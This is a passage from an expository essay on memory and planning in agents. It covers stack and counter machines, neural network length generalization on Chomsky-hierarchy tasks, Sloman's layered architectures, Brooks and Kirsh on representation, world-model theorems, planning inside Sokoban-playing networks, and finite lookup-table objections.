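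A stack solves the problem. The machine pushes each opening bracket onto the stack, and at each closing bracket it pops the top symbol and checks that the types match. Given ([)], it reaches the round closing bracket when a square opening bracket is on top of the stack, so it rejects the string.

The argument against counters applies to machines that take one step per symbol. With no limit on steps, two counters can imitate a stack by storing its contents as one number. The number starts at 1. The machine doubles it to push a round bracket, and doubles it and adds one to push a square bracket. Halving the number pops the last bracket, and the remainder gives its type. But the machine can only double a number by repeatedly subtracting one from its counter and adding two to the other. With 20 brackets open, the number is over a million, so the next push takes more than a million steps. Extra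 time does not help a finite-state machine, which still has only k states.

### Copies, and how people store sequences

A stack is less suited to copying. After pushing a, b and c, a machine must remove c and b to reach a, the first symbol it needs for a copy. A second stack could hold the removed symbols, and a tape would also work. This is why copying comes above mirror images in the hierarchy.

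People seem to show the opposite order of difficulty. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, taught adults sequences of matching pairs, either nested (ABC then CBA) or crossed (ABC then ABC). The adults learned both but found the crossed sequences easier. Their errors and response times fitted a queue, a memory that can only be read from the beginning. To produce a nested sequence from a queue, a person must go through the list to the last item, then start again to find the one before it, and so on. Each search is shorter than the previous one, so the responses should speed up.

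Any mechanism that handles unbounded nesting must be able to do what a stack does, but it does not have to work like one. A proof that a task needs this kind of memory therefore does not show which mechanism a given system uses.

### A test with trained networks

The proofs concern what a well-designed machine can do. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested what neural networks learn from training. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks from different levels of the hierarchy, using sequences of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. This measures length generalization, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training.

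Most of the tasks are simple to describe, such as reversing a string or adding two binary numbers. The networks had to produce an answer rather than accept or reject a string, because it is hard to choose a set of incorrect strings that fully tests a rule.

The main comparison covered five architectures. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed set of numbers. An LSTM is a recurrent network with memory cells that it can also use to count. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes all the symbols together and usually relies on added information about their positions. The Stack-RNN and the Tape-RNN are recurrent networks that learn to operate a stack and a tape, respectively.

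Pushing and popping are all-or-nothing operations, but training works by small adjustments. The Stack-RNN therefore performs a weighted mixture of pushing, popping and doing nothing, and training can gradually shift the weights. The designers add the stack in one step, but its influence grows smoothly, as with the hidden unit in the XOR network.

The table gives the percentage of output symbols that each architecture's best run got right on the longer sequences. Random guessing scores 50%, or 20% for the arithmetic and sorting tasks. Delétang and colleagues counted a task as solved at 90%.

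| Task | Memory needed | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of b's even? | states only | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | stack | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic with brackets | stack | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Duplicate a string | tape | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Add binary numbers | tape | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
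| Sort five kinds of symbol | counters | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Multiply binary numbers | tape | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |

The plain RNN solved all four regular tasks and nothing else. Adding a stack let it solve three of the four tasks that need a stack, and a tape let it solve four more. No architecture in this comparison solved multiplication, square roots or equations with an unknown.

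The networks' internal activity supports the view that they succeeded because of the added memory. When reversing a string, the Stack-RNN pushed every symbol until the input ended and then popped them one by one. In arithmetic with brackets, it pushed its running result when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed. When it only had to check whether a string had an even number of b's, it didn't use the stack.

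LSTMs and transformers fit the hierarchy less well. Both solved sorting, which is context-sensitive but only requires counting how often each symbol occurs. But transformers failed at checking for an even number of b's, which needs only two states.

### Why more data did not help

Delétang and colleagues gave transformers up to 100 times more training and up to 25 layers instead of five. On string reversal, the five-layer transformer's score fell from 61.6% to 56.5% with the extra training, and the 25-layer one ended at 50%. The extra examples still had at most 40 symbols, so they contained no information about position 41.

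Delétang and colleagues suspect that the position signals cause the failure, because these signals take new values on longer inputs. The transformer's first-layer activity looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols, but completely different for strings of 150.

Another problem appeared in the task of finding where a walk around a ring of five places ends. The transformer had learned to average over the input, which gives the proportion of steps in each direction instead of the number. One extra step changes the proportion by 1/8 in a walk of 8 steps, but by 1/400 in a walk of 400. As the walks get longer, the internal patterns for different answers move closer together until the network can no longer separate them.

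He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, generalise the point about positions. A position or a count keeps taking new values as the input grows, whereas checking whether two things match has only two possible results. If a network uses its position to answer, another network could give the same answers on all the training examples but different ones at later positions, and no number of short examples could distinguish the two. He and Wu tested this by giving the current step number to networks learning arithmetic without brackets. At length 500, the networks' accuracy fell to between 29% and 67%. On string reversal, the networks learned to ignore the step number and stayed accurate.

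The training examples must also be long enough to rule out simpler solutions. Delétang and colleagues' Stack-RNN failed to generalize when its training strings had fewer than 10 symbols, probably because it memorised them, but the same design succeeded when trained on longer strings.

### Limits of the experiment

The scores in the table come from the best of ten runs with different random starting weights. The Tape-RNN's best run added binary numbers perfectly, but its average across runs was 74.3%. Besides having a tape, it could take extra steps before answering, and one of its actions jumped along the tape by exactly the length of the input, which makes it much easier to duplicate a string.

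The networks were small, with transformers only 64 numbers wide, and in the main experiment they could not read back their own output. In another test, Delétang and colleagues let transformers read the part of the answer they had already written. In the best run, the transformer then duplicated strings perfectly, but accuracy at reversing strings stayed near chance. The transformers still could not write out intermediate steps the way language models do with chain of thought.

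A failed training run is also much weaker evidence than a proof. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that some setting of the weights might solve a task that training never solved, so their results show what these networks learned but don't establish the limits of what they can represent.

A more powerful memory can be harder to learn to use. A nondeterministic stack tracks many possible stacks at once, and *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) notes that RNNs with one can recognise every context-free language. But in Delétang and colleagues' tests, such a network scored only 62.4% on reversal, which the ordinary Stack-RNN solved. It always found the missing symbol in a duplicated string, but it still did so when they cut its stack to a single cell, so this success did not depend on an extendable memory.

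### Structured memory since 2022

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that small transformers struggle with these tasks. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) tested networks on accepting and rejecting strings and found that RNNs and LSTMs often did better than transformers. In *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026), four-layer transformers could learn ten of Delétang and colleagues' 15 tasks, but stayed at chance on solving equations and on arithmetic with or without brackets, whatever position signals they used.

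Transformers can handle nesting of limited depth. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), two-layer transformers matched 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep with at least 98.2% accuracy, even when matching brackets were far apart. The test strings were new but of the same kind as the training strings.

He and Wu reran the original 15 tasks with a memory of their own design. It stores each symbol under the current value of a "clock", a counter that returns to zero after a fixed number of steps. A trained network moves the clock forwards, backwards or to zero, and receives whatever the memory last stored at that value, but is not given the value. To reverse a string, the network moves the clock forwards while reading the string and backwards while producing the answer, which makes the memory work like a stack. To duplicate a string, it sets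 the clock to zero and runs it forwards again.

With the same training and test lengths as in 2022, this system solved nine tasks to a stricter standard of 99%. No LSTM or transformer solved reversal, duplication, stack manipulation, binary addition or a string-reordering task, which were five of the nine. Of the system's 30 runs that fitted the training lengths, 27 generalized, compared with 12 of 19 for LSTMs and 0 of 19 for transformers.

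The learned rule also did not depend on the size of the memory. He and Wu trained the system to reverse strings of at most five symbols, then gave it clocks with longer cycles without training it further. It reversed a string of a million symbols without error. When a string is too long for the clock, the clock's readings repeat and the system retrieves some wrong symbols. With a cycle of 60 steps and a random string of 120 binary symbols, the first 60 answers are right and about half of the rest are right by chance, so the predicted accuracy is 75%. The measured scores were on average within 0.27 percentage points of such predictions.

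He and Wu built the memory by hand, and the network learned only how to use it. The memory did not help with every task, since no run learned arithmetic with brackets to the 99% standard, even at the training lengths.

Stacks can also improve models of ordinary language. *StackTrans* (2025) places stacks between the layers of a transformer. Its 360-million-parameter model outperformed several open language models with two to three times as many parameters.

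Models can also achieve length generalization without a built-in stack or tape. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports perfect length generalization in tiny transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that state space models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, achieve length generalization when they use tools. An external tool can give such a model the extra storage it lacks.

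## What can a deliberating agent do that a reacting one cannot?

Sloman's step from reacting to deliberating also depends on memory. A stack holds structures that a system has started but not finished. A deliberating agent needs memory to hold things that have not happened, such as two possible routes home, while it chooses between them.

### Reacting and deliberating

In a purely reactive agent, information from the sensors triggers responses automatically, though one response can block another. Sloman points out that an agent can work this way whatever it is made of, whether a neural network, a list of if-then rules or a hard-wired circuit. A reactive agent can also learn, because training can tune its responses or add new ones. Sloman thinks insects may be purely reactive, and perhaps deer too.

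Deliberation requires a memory in which the agent can build temporary structures, such as alternative plans, then compare them and discard the worse ones before acting. Sloman calls this the core difference between deliberative and reactive designs.

Suppose two robots have to reach a charger on the far side of a table. The reactive one heads for the charger and turns whenever something blocks its way. The deliberative one represents a route to the left of the table and a route to the right, finds that a chair blocks the left one, and sets off to the right. Both may take the same path, so we could not tell them apart by watching a single trip.

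The memory also has to keep plans separate from actions. If thinking about a fire set off the same responses as a real fire, an agent could not think about fires without running away. Sloman suggests that an architecture could store information about imagined situations in an "encapsulated" form that blocks its normal uses. The same mechanism would help with telling stories, recalling the past and representing beliefs that the agent does not share.

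The processes that build and compare plans can themselves be reactive, responding to the contents of the memory instead of to the outside world. So deliberation does not need a new kind of basic component. Neither did the XOR network, whose hidden unit was an ordinary threshold unit in a new place.

### Why new situations call for deliberation

A reactive agent does well as long as evolution, training or a designer has supplied a response for every situation it meets. It fails when a new situation calls for a new combination of actions. With N possible actions at each of K steps, there are Nᴷ possible sequences, so ten actions and six steps give a million. Trying them all at a minute each would take almost two years, and some might kill the agent.

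An agent with an internal model of its surroundings can try the sequences in the model first. There are still a million of them, but each trial is quick and harmless. The agent can also reject many sequences at once. If the model predicts that a certain first action leads over a cliff, the agent can rule out all 100,000 sequences that begin with it. An agent without a model, or with one that leaves out the cliff, might have to go over the cliff to find out.

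### What deliberation costs

In a reactive system, each ability has its own circuit, so many can run at once. A deliberative system uses the same general mechanism for one problem after another, so its tasks compete for it, and the agent can run out of capacity in a way that a reactive one does not. The agent also needs a way to store a good plan and find it again when a similar problem comes up. If carrying out an old plan uses the mechanism that made it, the agent cannot work on a new problem at the same time.

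Sloman suggests that practice transfers plans to the reactive system. A learner driver has to think about each gear change, while an experienced driver can change gear and plan a route at the same time. Learning to sight-read music or to program seems to work the same way. Sloman compares this transfer to compiling a program, which translates it from a language that suits programmers into one that suits the machine. But he leaves open whether the plan changes form or the reactive system uses the same structure faster and less flexibly.

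An agent may need deliberation to acquire a skill but not to use it. Someone who studied only experienced drivers could easily underestimate how much deliberation it takes to learn to drive.

A deliberating agent can use the outside world to extend its limited short-term memory, as a chess player does by staring at the board while choosing a move, though advanced players can do without the board. Interruptions are another problem, because new motives can arise when the deliberative system is already overloaded. Sloman and his colleagues propose an attention filter to protect thinking that is urgent, important and difficult.

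### Meta-management

A deliberating agent can spend all day on a problem that has no solution. Sloman's third layer, meta-management, monitors the deliberative system, evaluates how well it is doing and redirects it. The objectives of meta-management might include not failing at too many tasks, not letting one goal interfere with another, and not using a slow method when a faster one is available.

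One reason for having a meta-management layer is that a deliberative system works partly with its own stored plans. These change as the agent learns, so a way of thinking that suited a beginner may suit an expert badly. Meta-management may have a lot in common with deliberation, but Sloman treats it as separate because an agent can deliberate without it, as he conjectures many animals do.

Sloman argues that meta-management, the layer that monitors deliberation, can also monitor itself, so the agent needs neither a fourth layer nor an endless series of monitors. But meta-management probably can't monitor everything. Fast circuits may pass only simplified signals upwards, which would leave the higher layers, like the senior managers of a large organisation, with incomplete and sometimes misleading information.

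Sloman also gives an engineering argument that layered designs are simpler and less prone to error. Instead of building one mechanism that copes with every circumstance, a designer can build several, each suited to one kind of situation, and add another that decides when to switch between them. Without this extra mechanism, each of the others would have to keep checking whether to hand over control, and to which one. The argument leaves open whether a design without the extra layer could produce the same behaviour.

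### Brooks's case against representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that most intelligent behaviour needs no deliberation. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh described and questioned this view in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991). In Kirsh's account, Brooks and like-minded roboticists held that 97% of human activity may run on the kinds of control mechanism we share with insects.

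Brooks built robots out of small finite-state machines, each sampling perhaps 10 or 20 bits of information at a time. Every activity, such as wandering or avoiding obstacles, had its own layer, and the wiring determined which layers could override others. Kirsh gives the example of a robot that collects drink cans, whose hand moves whenever the image in front of it stops shifting and contains a streak of red. Nothing inside the robot represents a goal or predicts what an action will do, although it seems to choose between goals.

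Brooks argued that a robot can look at the world when it needs information, instead of storing a description that may be out of date. Drawing inferences and searching memory are slow and error-prone, and may take longer than the situation allows. He also thought researchers had made planning look central by assuming that the senses deliver a neat description of the world, then solving problems stated in those terms.

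A jigsaw puzzle shows how far an agent can get by reacting. The player does not need to look ahead, because at any moment several pieces could go in correctly, and a correct piece never gets in the way of a later one. The player also does not need to work out each piece's whole shape, because trying a piece in a gap often reveals the detail that matters.

### Kirsh's reply

Kirsh accepts that such methods can control a surprising amount of behaviour. But they work only when the agent can perceive enough clues from where it is, and when no action that looks right now has irreversible bad effects later. Otherwise the agent has to represent alternative actions to find out which of them lead to dead ends. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that go beyond this limit:

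- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour often has to be predicted
- responding to things out of sight, such as future dangers
- following advice or a recipe, or adapting a strategy from another situation
- solving problems, such as how to make room for a new pot in the fridge
- creative activities, such as conversation and musical performance

Someone making tea for guests has to know how many people are coming and whether there are enough cups. Stacking the cups on a tray also takes foresight, because the stack has to stay upright while being carried to the sitting room.

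A robot could do without internal search if it could go back after a wrong turn, but it would have to recognise a place it had only seen from the other side. Many animals can tell by scent whether they have been somewhere before. People often leave markers, and where they can't, they need a memory of the scene that does not depend on viewing angle.

Kirsh also doubts that wiring can settle conflicts between many desires. A simple robot could open the fridge and act on its strongest need. But a hungry person might give up an unappetising breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch, because taste, comfort and diet matter as well as hunger. Failures raise a similar problem, since the same fault can need different repairs on different occasions. When the usual fixes fail, a radio repairer starts to reason about the cause. A finite-state machine with every answer built in would need a vast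 number of states, and its designer would have to do the reasoning in advance.

In this reply, Kirsh mainly defends concepts, which have uses beyond planning. Having concepts means being able to apply the same property to different objects and different properties to the same object, which is close to the variable binding that predicate logic requires. An agent can use concepts to remember a similar case or take advice without comparing two plans.

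Kirsh's reply also falls short of a proof, since at several points he writes only that it is hard to see how an agent could manage without representations. He concedes that we can't tell whether memory is too slow for most actions without knowing how long a given creature takes to use it. His best evidence on speed is that speakers choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds, which suggests that at least some conceptual processing is fast.

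### Combining the two

Making tea involves both deliberative and reactive control. Kirsh thinks that once the cups and biscuits are laid out, mechanisms like those in Brooks's robots could take over the pouring and stirring.

Sloman's H-CogAff, an outline of a human-like architecture, combines reactive, deliberative and meta-management layers that run at the same time. People's senses and muscles keep working while they think, so Sloman rejects the common picture of an agent that perceives, then thinks, then acts. He cites Brooks's layered robots as an example of control at several levels at once.

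H-CogAff also has an alarm system, which watches for emergencies and can make the whole agent freeze or flee. It has to be fast, so it uses crude pattern recognition and sometimes raises false alarms. Training can reduce these, and meta-management can adjust how easily an alarm interrupts other processes.

Perception can serve two layers at once. The sight of a cup can guide the hand directly while also helping the agent decide how to pick it up. Sloman therefore thinks researchers should study which kind of mechanism suits which task instead of arguing over which is best. But H-CogAff is still a sketch of how the parts might fit together, and he admitted in 1996 that his group's working programs lagged far behind its ideas.

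### Can an agent do without a model of the world?

Brooks thought that the world could serve as its own model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea mathematically by asking whether an agent could be good at achieving a wide range of goals without having learned how its actions change the world.

Their environments have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to a given next state with a fixed probability. The agent can always see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities. This is narrower than everyday usage in AI, where the term also covers video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes.

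A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of goals in it. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is the length of its longest sequence.

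The failure rate δ limits how far an agent can fall short of the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This must hold for every goal up to depth n.

Now let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Theorem 1 states that when n is greater than 1, an observer can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, and that

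error in the estimate ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for P = 0.5.

| Depth n | Limit when δ = 0.1 | Limit when δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

When P is 0.5, a blind guess cannot be wrong by more than 0.5. With δ = 0.1, the theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee only from n = 4. At n = 1 the formula divides by zero, so there is no guarantee. The limit on the error tightens smoothly as n increases, so there is no depth at which an accurate model suddenly becomes necessary.

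An unreliable agent can also reveal an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. At δ = 0.9, it may fail nine times out of ten where the best agent would succeed, but at depth 1,000 the estimate is still within 0.07 of the true probability. For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, δ is 0.1 and n is 100, the limit on the error is about 0.015, so it might be impossible to tell from the agent's choices whether the event happens once in a hundred times or never.

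### How choices reveal a probability

In the proof, the agent faces pairs of alternative goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.3, and the agent has to pull it ten times. Its first move must commit it to one of two goals. For example, it might step left for "the hatch opens at most r times" and right for "the hatch opens more than r times".

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better choice |
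|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | more than r |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than r |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most r |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most r |

The best agent switches sides at r = 3. This happens only if the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36, so an observer who has never seen the lever can infer this range from the agent's first moves. With 100 pulls, the best agent switches at r = 30, which narrows the range to 0.296 to 0.306.

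A less reliable agent may switch at the wrong point, so the observer learns less. If δ is 0.4, the agent may choose "at most 2" with a 0.38 chance of success, because that is more than 60% of the other option's 0.62. Depth matters because each pull uses two simple goals, pulling the lever and getting the required result, and the opening move uses one more. Ten pulls make a goal of depth 21, while a goal of depth 1 has room only for the opening move.

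### Agents with only immediate goals

This method fails at depth 1, but that does not prove that every method would. Richens and colleagues settle part of the question with Theorem 2, which concerns agents whose goals must all be met immediately after the first action. They prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices put no limit on any of the probabilities.

An agent of this kind needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For example, it should press the left button whether the left and right buttons work 60% and 40% of the time or 99% and 1%.

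Theorem 2 does not cover some goals of depth 1. Depth counts the goals in a sequence, not the steps, so "eventually reach the far side of the building" has depth 1 however long the walk. Neither theorem establishes whether an agent with only such goals would need a world model.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With more experience, the agent could handle deeper goals and the recovered model became more accurate. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, even though the theorem's guarantee did not apply to this agent because it failed completely at some goals of every depth.

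### Agents that act at random or cannot see where they are

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees its state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that tosses a coin to decide between "at most r" and "more than r" picks the better alternative half the time, so it does at least half as well as the best agent without knowing anything about the lever. For this reason, Cifuentes's theorem for randomized agents requires δ to be below 0.5. The theorem also gives a looser limit. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the limit is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that does not randomize.

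Cifuentes also found simpler questions for the agent, which compare two unbroken runs of results instead of the number of openings in ten pulls. If the hatch opens with probability 0.3, an optimal agent will bet on three failures in a row (probability 0.34) over a single success (0.30), but on a single success over four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices alone place the hatch's probability of opening between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that do not randomize, the error with such questions shrinks faster with depth, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

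The result for randomized agents still holds when the agent cannot see where it is, even if every state looks the same. This is because the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the lever and pull it as often as necessary. It only has to think about its first move, when it chooses which alternative to bet on. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delays were penalized. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw no difference between states could be optimal while knowing nothing about the probabilities.

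Random choice can sometimes substitute for memory. In one of Cifuentes's examples, two places look identical, but the agent has to take action *a* in one and action *b* in the other to reach its goal. An agent that always responds to the same sight in the same way never reaches the goal, but one that picks between *a* and *b* at random is certain to reach it eventually, without planning or remembering anything.

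### A model is not yet a planner

These theorems apply to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its architecture, so they do not distinguish reactive agents from deliberative ones. If a reactive agent met the conditions, an observer could recover a world model from its behaviour too.

In the lever example, an agent could look up its first move in a list with one entry for each value of r. An observer could work out from the list how often the hatch opens, but nothing in the agent would have to build two plans and compare them. This leaves aside how large such a list could grow. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. In Cifuentes's proof, the best agent spends nearly all its time wandering at random.

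Zhu describes several ways knowledge of the world can guide action. An agent can use it to plan when it has to make a decision or to generate imaginary experience for training a policy, or a learned policy can act on it directly. Only planning at the time of decision is deliberation in Sloman's sense. An agent trained on imaginary experience could then simply react.

The theorems count against Brooks's strongest claim, at least in environments like these, because an agent cannot reliably achieve long sequences of goals unless its behaviour reflects how the world works. The theorems don't show whether the agent has the kind of memory that Sloman described, and researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out.

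### Plans inside agents trained without a planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but can never pull them, so a box in a corner is usually stuck for good. A move that looks helpful can therefore make the puzzle impossible to solve, which makes Sokoban unlike a jigsaw and puts it beyond Kirsh's limit. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, like planning without variables.

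Some game-playing programs include an explicit planner, such as MuZero, which searches possible futures using a learned model of the game. *Model-free* agents have no separate part for predicting what will happen, and learn from rewards which actions to take. One such agent, DRC, still plays Sokoban better than MuZero and improves when it has extra time to compute. This could mean that it plans, or only that it has learned complicated rules of thumb.

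*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for plans inside a DRC agent. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. The agent studied is a recurrent network with three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of an eight-by-eight board. It updates these numbers three times before each move and was trained on 250 million moves.

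They first tested whether simple classifiers could read the agent's future moves from these numbers. For each square, one classifier predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Another predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it. The classifiers did far better than similar ones given only the board, which suggests that the agent had already worked out its future moves. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares helped very little, so the agent seems to store each part of its plan in the numbers for the square it concerns.

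Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of the agent's plan, and Bush and colleagues could watch it change. In one puzzle, the agent first planned an obvious route, found that it would not work and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it planned to push a box to. It extended plans forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and worked on several parts at once.

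Altering the stored plans could steer the agent into carrying out different ones, so the plans were not just a by-product of decisions made elsewhere in the network. The plans also appeared during training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network stored a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 10³⁰ sequences of 50 moves, although many of them lead to the same position. Searching 25 steps from each end reduces the total to about 2 × 10¹⁵ sequences.

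The network also "paced" in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gave it more time to compute before it committed itself. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that training rewarded this habit. A purely reactive agent would have no plan to improve while it paced.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that certain groups of numbers in the network, which they call path channels, record the direction in which the network plans to push a box from each square. The connections between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a world model. The network uses these connections to extend a path from one square to the next. The connections can also carry a negative signal back along a path, which erases its last few steps and lets an alternative appear, much as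 a conventional search program backtracks from a dead end.

These networks therefore have much of what Sloman described. They build temporary plans in a memory that they reuse for every puzzle, and they discard plans that fail. It is less clear whether they compare complete plans side by side, because the backtracking that Taufeeque and colleagues describe looks more like repairing one plan than choosing between two.

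The networks learned during training to use a memory that their designers had built in. This memory is laid out like the board, and the network can update it several times before it moves. The evidence is also limited to one type of network playing one game, in which the agent sees the whole board and nothing moves unless the agent moves it.

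## If every real agent is finite, do these boundaries matter?

The proof that nesting needs a stack assumes that nesting can go on without limit. Likewise, some sentences of predicate logic can't be replaced by any finite list, but only when the domain is infinite. No animal, person or computer meets infinitely many of anything, so one might accept these proofs and still doubt that they apply to real agents.

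The objection goes like this:

1. A real agent lasts for a limited time, and its senses can register only a limited number of different inputs. It can therefore meet only finitely many sequences of inputs.
2. A table can list every such sequence with the right response to it.
3. A design with no stack, variables or planner can follow the table.
4. So for every real agent that has one of these mechanisms, there is a possible agent that lacks it and behaves in the same way. The boundary separates only idealised machines that never run out of time or memory.

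### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block described an agent of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a machine that takes an hour-long typed Turing test. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list all the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence.

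In another version, the machine stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one sensible reply to each thing the judge might say. This machine is a finite-state machine, with one state for each node in the tree.

Block argues that the same method could work for seeing and moving as well as typing. Martians might have eyes that send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. A grid of 10 by 10 dots allows 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰, and only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a limited time. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent for having eyes that work this way.

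Block used the machine to argue that the capacity to behave intelligently is not enough for intelligence. The machine has that capacity, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls this the best argument against tests like Turing's. If Block is right, a table that could do everything a person can would still differ from the person in design, and that difference would matter.

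But the table would be enormous. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The tree needs only one reply to each of the judge's 50 sentences, but it still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ particles, so a machine that stored one reply on each particle would run out of particles at the judge's sixth sentence.

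Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. This is enough for an argument about the concept of intelligence, but it doesn't save the finite-table objection, which starts from the limits of real agents. The limits that make a real agent's situations finite also limit the size of the table it can store.

### Reactions worked out in advance

Some researchers in the 1980s tried to build practical agents that did their reasoning beforehand. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Marcel Schoppers (1987) started from a goal without fixing the starting situation. A planner works out a suitable reaction to each situation it anticipates, and the robot then reacts to whatever it finds. In the paper's example, a baby wanders around knocking over the blocks that a robot is stacking. The robot does not have to plan again after each disturbance, because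 it already has a reaction to the new arrangement.

In *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (1990), Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling describe Ruler, a language in which a programmer writes rules about the world and chooses which conditions the agent should track. A compiler then uses logical proof methods to generate a circuit that tracks those conditions.

*Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a survey page from 1994, quotes an example in which the programmer specifies that a certain input means it is raining, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. If the agent also has a sensor for the sun, the finished circuit needs only one stored bit. The circuit sets this bit to "wet" if it is raining, or if the bit was already "wet" and the sun is not out. It contains no rules and carries out no proofs, yet it gives the same answer that reasoning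 from the rules would give, in a fixed time.

This is a better case for the objection than Block's machine, because people can build such circuits. How far the method extends depends on how large the circuits become.

### The size of the table

Suppose an agent has to check two types of bracket that never nest more than 20 deep. The proof about unlimited nesting no longer applies, so a finite-state machine can do the task. But it must distinguish every possible sequence of open brackets, because the closing brackets that are right for one sequence are wrong for any other. There is one sequence with nothing open, two with one bracket open, four with two open, and so on:

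1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,151

The machine also needs a state for strings that are already invalid, which brings the total to 2,097,152. With four symbols (two opening and two closing brackets), its table of next states has 8,388,608 entries. A stack machine can do the same job with 20 cells and one rule for each symbol.

| Greatest depth | Sequences to tell apart | Stack cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 3 |
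| 10 | 2,047 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 20 |
| 40 | about 2.2 × 10¹² | 40 |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 100 |

A stack with 20 cells is also a finite-state machine. Each arrangement of its contents is a state, and it has as many states as the table. But its behavior takes less to specify, because the table needs separate entries for every state, while the stack machine's rules read only the top cell of the stack. One more level of nesting doubles the table but adds only one cell to the stack. The two designs therefore differ in succinctness, and the gap grows exponentially with depth.

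### Ginsberg's counting argument

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg argued that universal plans usually grow in this way. He defined a universal plan as a function that assigns an action to every possible situation, and considered a robot with n sensors that are each on or off. If every combination can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations. Even if the robot has only two choices in each situation, to act or not, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans.

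Ginsberg then counts the circuits that could carry out these plans. A gate with two inputs can be any of 16 types. Each gate input, and the circuit's final output, can come from any gate or sensor. With g gates, this allows at most

16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹

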